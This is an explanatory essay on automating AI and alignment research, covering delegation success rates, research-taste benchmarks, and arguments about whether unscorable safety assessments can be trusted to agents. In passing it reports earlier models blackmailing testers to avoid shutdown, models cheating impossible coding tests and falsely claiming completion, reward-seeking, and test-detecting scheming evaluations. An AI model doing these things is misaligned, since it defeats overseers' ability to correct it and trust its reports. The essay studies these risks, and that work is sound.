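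People therefore give AI fuzzy work, including some of the choice of what to work on, when they can read the answer and decide what to do with it. They followed up about a third of their requests with questions, checks or corrections, more often when a request needed more expertise. An agent that runs unattended for hours gets no correction of this kind unless it is built into the task, which may be one reason people give coding agents so much more coding than planning.

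### Success rates at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration*, with success rates for delegated work. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The overall rate combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model to answer requests.

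The figures count against a simple rule that agents do well wherever a program can check the result. Under that rule, inference code should be among the agents' best work, because a test can compare its output with a known correct output and measure its speed. Monitoring a training run involves more interpretation, since a sudden change in a graph may be a fault or harmless.

Other differences between the two kinds of task could explain the 54-point gap. Inference code has to run fast on particular hardware and fit into a large body of existing software. Testing it properly may also be slow and expensive, whereas Jason Wei's conditions for a verifiable task include a check that takes seconds. A task that is checkable in principle may still be too slow or expensive to practice many times. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one factor.

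The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. If agents always completed 60% of crisp tasks and 10% of fuzzy ones, and crisp tasks grew from 26% of delegated work in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The task shares and completion rates in this example are invented, and better models surely account for part of the real increase, but a success rate for delegated work always depends on both the agents and the people who choose the tasks.

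OpenAI's earlier success rates also left out some tasks. For the September report, a model classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to avoid guesswork, but it removes the cases in which nobody could easily tell whether the agent had done well, so the success rates would not reflect a decline in a model's performance on such work.

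OpenAI's researchers supplied some of this missing information in interviews. According to The Rundown AI, they still criticised the agents' research judgment and their careless, low-quality output. When asked about some of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

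### Giving everyone the same problem

Researchers can measure ability separately from delegation by giving every model the same problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark with two sets of problems in physics, chemistry and biology. One set has 100 olympiad questions with short answers. The other has 60 research tasks, each with a ten-point rubric, and a response needs at least seven points to pass. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

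We would expect this gap if models were better at work with checkable answers, but it is weak evidence for that. A response that earns six points out of ten counts as a failure, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 earned only a quarter of the points. The research questions may also have been harder. Another model, GPT-5, could grade them using rubrics, so both sets of questions are toward the easily checked end of research. OpenAI noted that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can come up with new hypotheses.

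These scores are also dated, because models can improve quickly. On GPQA, an earlier science benchmark, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, so the FrontierScience results show the gap between two kinds of question at the end of 2025 but don't measure the ability of current models.

Anthropic has run a more direct comparison of research judgment. Its *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic looked at points in research sessions where someone had to choose the next step, and compared a model's choice with the researcher's. In November 2025, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure was 64% for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

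This suggests that agents may be able to make more research decisions than people currently give them. But the next step in a session is a small decision whose consequences often appear within hours. Choosing a research programme, or recognising that a whole approach is a dead end, takes much longer to assess. In the same summary, Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. The percentages also depend on how reliably anyone can tell which of two steps was better.

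### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

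The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news report on the assessment, states that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors.

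METR's main estimate does not cover tasks without clear specifications. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. The models might be improving just as quickly at loosely specified tasks, or much more slowly. A benchmark index can't show which, because it includes only tasks that can be scored reliably.

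A score can overstate progress even on a single task. An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), compared automatic scoring of an agent's code changes with a review of everything a software project would require. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, succeeded on 38% of the issues by automatic scoring. METR concluded that this overestimated its ability, because working code could still lack adequate tests or documentation, or be too hard to maintain. Incomplete rubrics can overstate progress in the same way.

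### From delegated work to training data

If agents learn from the work they do, today's choice of problems could affect what future models are good at. Wen and colleagues suggest using the complete logs of their agents' research to train later agents. The logs would be valuable because they include the failed experiments that published papers leave out. They would also cover only outcome-gradable problems.

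Under the two-family model, agents trained on these logs would improve most at problems with scores. Researchers would then have more reason to delegate such problems, and the next set of logs would contain even more of them. People would select tasks much as the validity filter does, by delegating problems that they expect agents to solve and whose results they can check. The share of fuzzy work in the training data could therefore fall even if no proposer wrote any tasks.

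None of the published records can test this yet. OpenAI's figures cover less than a year, and planning was a minimal share of its agents' output throughout, so it could not have fallen much. A useful record would list the research problems people considered delegating, which ones they delegated, and why they kept the rest. Researchers could also give agents a random sample of the problems people had kept. If the agents did well, habit or caution would explain much of the present division of labour. If the agents did badly, people would have been right to keep those problems, and more practice on scored problems would help only as far as the skill transferred to the kind people had kept.

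## Arguments about the alignment work that cannot be scored

Researchers who work on automating alignment disagree about whether the research problems that people keep for themselves are few and easy to work around or are the ones on which safety depends. Most of their claims are still untested.

### Three ways to evaluate research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a metric improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", which includes biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue about the work.

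Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is number-go-up work, as were the two Anthropic trials. Carlsmith's examples of normal science include the finding that models become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Conceptual work includes figuring out how an AI might deceive its developers before any AI can, and building an overall case that a system is safe to deploy.

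Evaluation gets harder along this line because there are fewer outside checks. A metric can be read directly. In normal science, people have to interpret the results, but a wrong interpretation usually leads to some prediction that a later experiment can contradict, and mathematicians can check a proof. Carlsmith credits the sciences' good record to experiment and formal methods, and points out that fields with less access to them have a harder time. For example, neuroscientists can't experiment freely on brains, and economists often can't run controlled trials. Conceptual research has neither check, at least when someone must decide whether to rely on it, and disagreements in such fields persist.

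The categories describe how people evaluate work, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Work can also change category. Ideas about deceptive AI were conceptual until models became capable enough to experiment on.

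Even in normal science, some work is hard to check. People can usually confirm a flaw that an agent reports in an experiment, but if it reports that it found none, they have to take its word or search for themselves.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using that automated research to test ways of evaluating conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce an AI that does all alignment research as well as the best people, without major conceptual advances beforehand. He still expects the argument that such an AI is safe to be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

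### The case for working on what has a metric

Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task but argues that it need not wait for progress on such tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. They can use PGR, the measure from the weak-to-strong trial, for several problems in supervising stronger models. They can check models about to be released with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. For areas without a metric, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise against it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit.

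He also has some evidence that measurement leads to real improvement. Earlier models often blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 the measured rate has been close to zero.

Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is harder to measure. Leike replies that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's research time. He gives no number, but if the fraction were 5% and agents did everything else instantly, research could go twenty times as fast with people still making all of those decisions. Where the agents' taste is weak, he would let them try many things, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

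However, trying many things creates more work for the filter. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 10 matter, and a filter keeps 90% of those that matter and 5% of the rest. It passes 9 findings that matter and about 50 that don't. Replication would remove the flukes among the 50, but picking out the 9 would still take taste, because trivial results and results the agents have misinterpreted replicate as reliably as important ones.

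Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks Anthropic has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Many oversight techniques help a judge by setting out reasons for and against an answer, which would add little on a task where a first impression is as accurate as long deliberation.

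### A test of research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduces a benchmark that bears on this guess. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

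Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was right 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. Reasoning therefore seems to help one model on one labelled fuzzy task, which counts against Leike's guess. The evidence is weak, because guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and no other model did better than chance. Some of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. Their judgments depended too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and when Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs this affected.

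Before discussing the proposals, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed on which one was better only 53% of the time. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time, but only after that filtering. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle.

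The labels record what researchers preferred, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were useful.

### Judgment inside crisp tasks

Leike treats taste as a small, separate part of research. Jacob Pfau replied in a comment on the post that every part of research involves fuzzy judgment. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to structure the code, what to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. It is impractical to double-check every such choice.

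Pfau also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* with Bowkis and two others. The paper gives an example of how a small choice can ruin an experiment. An agent builds a test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it may detect that it is being tested and behave well. The result would then be worthless, even though the code ran correctly. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

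Many small choices can together put a project's conclusion at risk, even if most of them don't affect it, as defenders of automation can argue. If a project involves 200 such choices and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error that changes the conclusion, the project has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error. If the chance is 0.1% for each choice, the figure is 18%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

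Pfau's other main objection is that copies of one model make the same errors. He thinks people can trust science, even though individual scientists often judge badly, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Replication by copies lacks this protection. Suppose a model misinterprets 20% of results. If five copies erred independently, all five would misinterpret the same result about once in 3,000 times. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that every copy has, all five will be wrong together on 10% of results, and running fifty copies wouldn't help. Replication as Leike describes it therefore works well against chance errors in running an experiment but poorly against shared errors in interpreting it.

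People will probably keep reviewing the important results for some time, and once they notice a shared error, they can instruct agents to avoid it. Using models from different companies would also help, to the extent that those models miss different errors, but both remedies depend on someone noticing the error.

### When the reviewers are wrong too

Leike expects that people can read and understand the work of an automated researcher of about human ability, because alignment is their own field. But on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed, people may understand the work and still not see that it is wrong. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. Asking more of these experts would not have exposed the error. Physicists gave the idea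 up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about one hard-to-supervise task, the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. Developers would use it to decide whether to deploy a new model, which would then help to assess its successor. They can't directly observe how the new model would behave if it had the power to do serious harm, so they have to gather indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, judge how much each piece reveals about the new model, and combine the results.

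Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing this research are not scheming, but still expect them to make errors that people miss. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully. Later, agents may design the metrics as well as optimise against them, and a flaw in one metric would then affect every project that used it. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch errors like these fairly easily because the tasks are clearly defined.

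An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their example includes no numbers, so the ones that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that had a 90% chance of appearing if the model isn't scheming and a 45% chance if it is. Each result therefore doubles the odds that the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, those odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

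Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the researchers are 80% sure of the theory behind them. If the theory is wrong, the results reveal nothing and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The risk is about 10%, a hundred times the first estimate, even though no paper contains a mistake. Ninety more papers that relied on the same theory would leave it at about 10%. One study that raised confidence in the theory from 80% to 95% would lower the risk to 2.6%. An agent rewarded for producing reassuring results has no reason to run that study, and someone counting papers would not notice that it was missing.

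The same calculation applies to research by people, who also share assumptions. The argument that automation makes the problem worse depends on two claims: that agents share more assumptions than people do, because they have common weights and training data, and that the larger volume of papers makes a shared assumption harder to spot. Both are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate the size of either effect.

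### Tests that nobody can safely run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that researchers can't keep testing their answers to some alignment questions, which is how physicists eventually corrected their mistake about the aether. It describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but the result may not hold in people.

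Research that makes AI more capable gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. A good research idea may be hard to recognise, but it eventually raises benchmark scores, and a company can measure even something as vague as a document on company culture by its effect on profit. By contrast, the direct test of whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe alternatives are weak, because optimising research to look good to human evaluators may produce research that only looks good.

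If this difference persists, agents could automate capabilities research faster than alignment research, and alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable. Griffin adds in a note that comparing speeds is a simplification, because the outcome depends on whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level.

Carlsmith offers some reasons for comfort. Models that flatter or cheat their evaluators also hinder capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. Experiments on current AI models are quick and often need less computing power than capabilities research. But he recognises a limit similar to Griffin's. Developers can try again if cheating spoils a training run, but they might not get a second chance if the case for deploying a dangerous system is flawed.

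The disagreement is about how far results from weaker models apply to stronger ones. Experiments on today's models are safe, and if alignment changes only gradually as models improve, a long series of them could replace the dangerous test on a model capable of serious harm. But the series would miss any abrupt change in behaviour that occurs only once a model is that capable.

### Relying on skill to carry over

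If people can't grade the most important work, developers could train agents on work that people or programs can grade and rely on transfer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he was already seeing substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He compared reinforcement learning today with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as roughly predicting house prices from a list of sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics competitions and has moved on to code and many other tasks, and Amodei expects this broader training to improve generalisation in the same way.

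His one remaining doubt about the long run concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, many skills will carry over but some won't.

The comparison with GPT-2 leaves out that researchers could check whether GPT-2 generalised, by giving it new text and comparing its predictions with the words that came next. They have no such check for a safety assessment. The transfer experiments described earlier don't show that training transfers to safety assessments, since their open-ended tests were mostly everyday chat.

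Bowkis and colleagues describe a more targeted version. Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks seem close, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. Developers would use this approach because they can't grade the agent's experiment directly, so they also couldn't check whether the skill had transferred.

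Josh Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), argues that people can reward agents for good habits of inquiry, such as changing their minds when the evidence changes and pointing out important uncertainties, without having to grade their conclusions. He would use questions on which graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they don't reward answers they already agree with. Developers would then put their hard questions to a group of these agents, trained in slightly different ways, who would research and debate the answer.

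Clymer claims that the habits will carry over to questions nobody can grade if the agents aren't egregiously misaligned at the start and can stay that way. He counts agents as meeting this condition if they mostly do their work in earnest, as people do. He accepts that they may instead learn to sound reasonable to their graders. He requires only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would.

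This argument depends mostly on the condition about alignment. Commenters on Clymer's post objected that he considers earnest agents and plotting agents but neglects the many possibilities in between. One such possibility is an agent that seeks reward, a tendency Højmark and colleagues found in OpenAI's o3. Such an agent's behavior on graded questions would be a poor guide to its behavior on ungraded ones.

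Clymer proposes testing for transfer by training a model only on data from before 2020, then seeing whether it can forecast later events or rediscover the alignment research of 2020 to 2025. Carlsmith suggests a similar test with levels of difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be evidence that the training also transfers to level 3. Neither test can confirm transfer to work that nobody can grade, and both could mislead if the agent can tell which questions have known answers.

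A commenter on Clymer's post also distinguished agents that speed up research from agents that people hand decisions to. The commenter thought that agents able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times. That would not require any transfer to judgment. Another commenter doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work, since a tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over at least 90% of it.

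### Breaking judgments into parts

Developers could instead try to grade hard judgments directly by breaking them into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges only the step they disagree on. This suits deductive arguments, because one false step refutes the argument.

Some steps in a safety assessment are themselves judgments. For example, assessors might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new model, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always the case. He doesn't expect that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work split into small pieces and AI systems debating each one.

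The parts then have to be combined, which was also the problem with rubrics that left someone to weigh the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume this is straightforward, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. The effect of this dependence varies with the structure of the argument. Suppose a conclusion requires five claims to be true, each 95% likely. The conclusion is 77% likely if the claims are independent, and between 75% and 95% likely however they depend on one another. Suppose instead that any one of five safeguards would prevent a disaster, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is about three in ten million if they are independent, but 5% if they fail for the same reason. Ten papers that point to the same conclusion are like the five safeguards, so a small mistake about what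 they have in common can greatly change the answer.

Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and calculate probabilities from it. This works for known dependencies, but the network will omit any assumption that nobody has noticed.

Using less evidence would make the problem smaller. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its content. Developers could score the replacement by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from it. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, even a replacement with a perfect score would share it.

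Different kinds of evidence are less likely to all fail for the same reason. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, Pfau and others announced in June 2026, plans to have agents work on mathematical theory and experiments together, so that a false result has to pass both checks. If each check missed 10% of false results and their errors were independent, 1% would pass both. The founders accept that their proofs will cover only simplified cases. They are investing heavily in automation but are still not confident that it will work in time, even if the agents aren't scheming.

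### What results would change minds

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish. The first two tests in this table follow from Pfau's objections, and Bowkis and colleagues proposed the last three.

| Disagreement | Test | Result that would support automation | Result that would support the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether small choices inside crisp tasks matter | Experts remake a random sample of an agent's choices and repeat the analysis | The conclusions almost never change | They often change, and reviewers had not noticed a problem |
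| Whether copies of a model share errors | Copies, other companies' models and people separately interpret results whose meaning later became clear | Copies repeat each other's errors no more often than people do | Copies repeat them much more often |
| Whether skill carries over to research judgment | Agents continue real projects that ended after their training data did | Agents trained on checkable tasks choose next steps as well as the original researchers | They improve at running experiments but not at choosing them |
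| Whether agents can combine related evidence | Agents forecast groups of events that have causes in common | Their combined forecasts are accurate | They are overconfident when the events depend on each other |
| Whether people can find hidden errors | One team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another looks for them with AI help | Reviewers find nearly all the serious errors | Reviewers approve papers with serious errors |

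The second test needs the comparison with people because hard questions mislead everyone, so some overlap between two copies' errors would prove little. If two copies were each wrong on 20% of the questions, they would both be wrong on 4% by chance. An overlap of 15% would be alarming if pairs of people overlapped on 6%, but much less so if they overlapped on 14%.

Researchers could also easily test Leike's guess about reasoning further by repeating the *TASTE* experiment with several hundred pairs of proposals whose results are now known. If accuracy rose steadily with reasoning effort in most models, the lack of progress in 2025 would seem to come from the tasks or the models of that time. If accuracy stayed flat, a longer debate or a more elaborate oversight method would be unlikely to help.

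Experiments can't settle everything in dispute. Every test in the table uses questions whose answers are available by the time someone grades them, but Griffin is concerned with questions that can't be answered safely. Failing these tests would be more informative than passing them, because there is little reason to trust agents on questions people can't check if they judge badly on questions people can. Carlsmith would count a pass as real evidence about the harder questions, while Bowkis and colleagues would also want either a theory that predicts when skill carries over or some way to grade the harder work itself. How much of the remaining risk to accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what other developers would do in the meantime.
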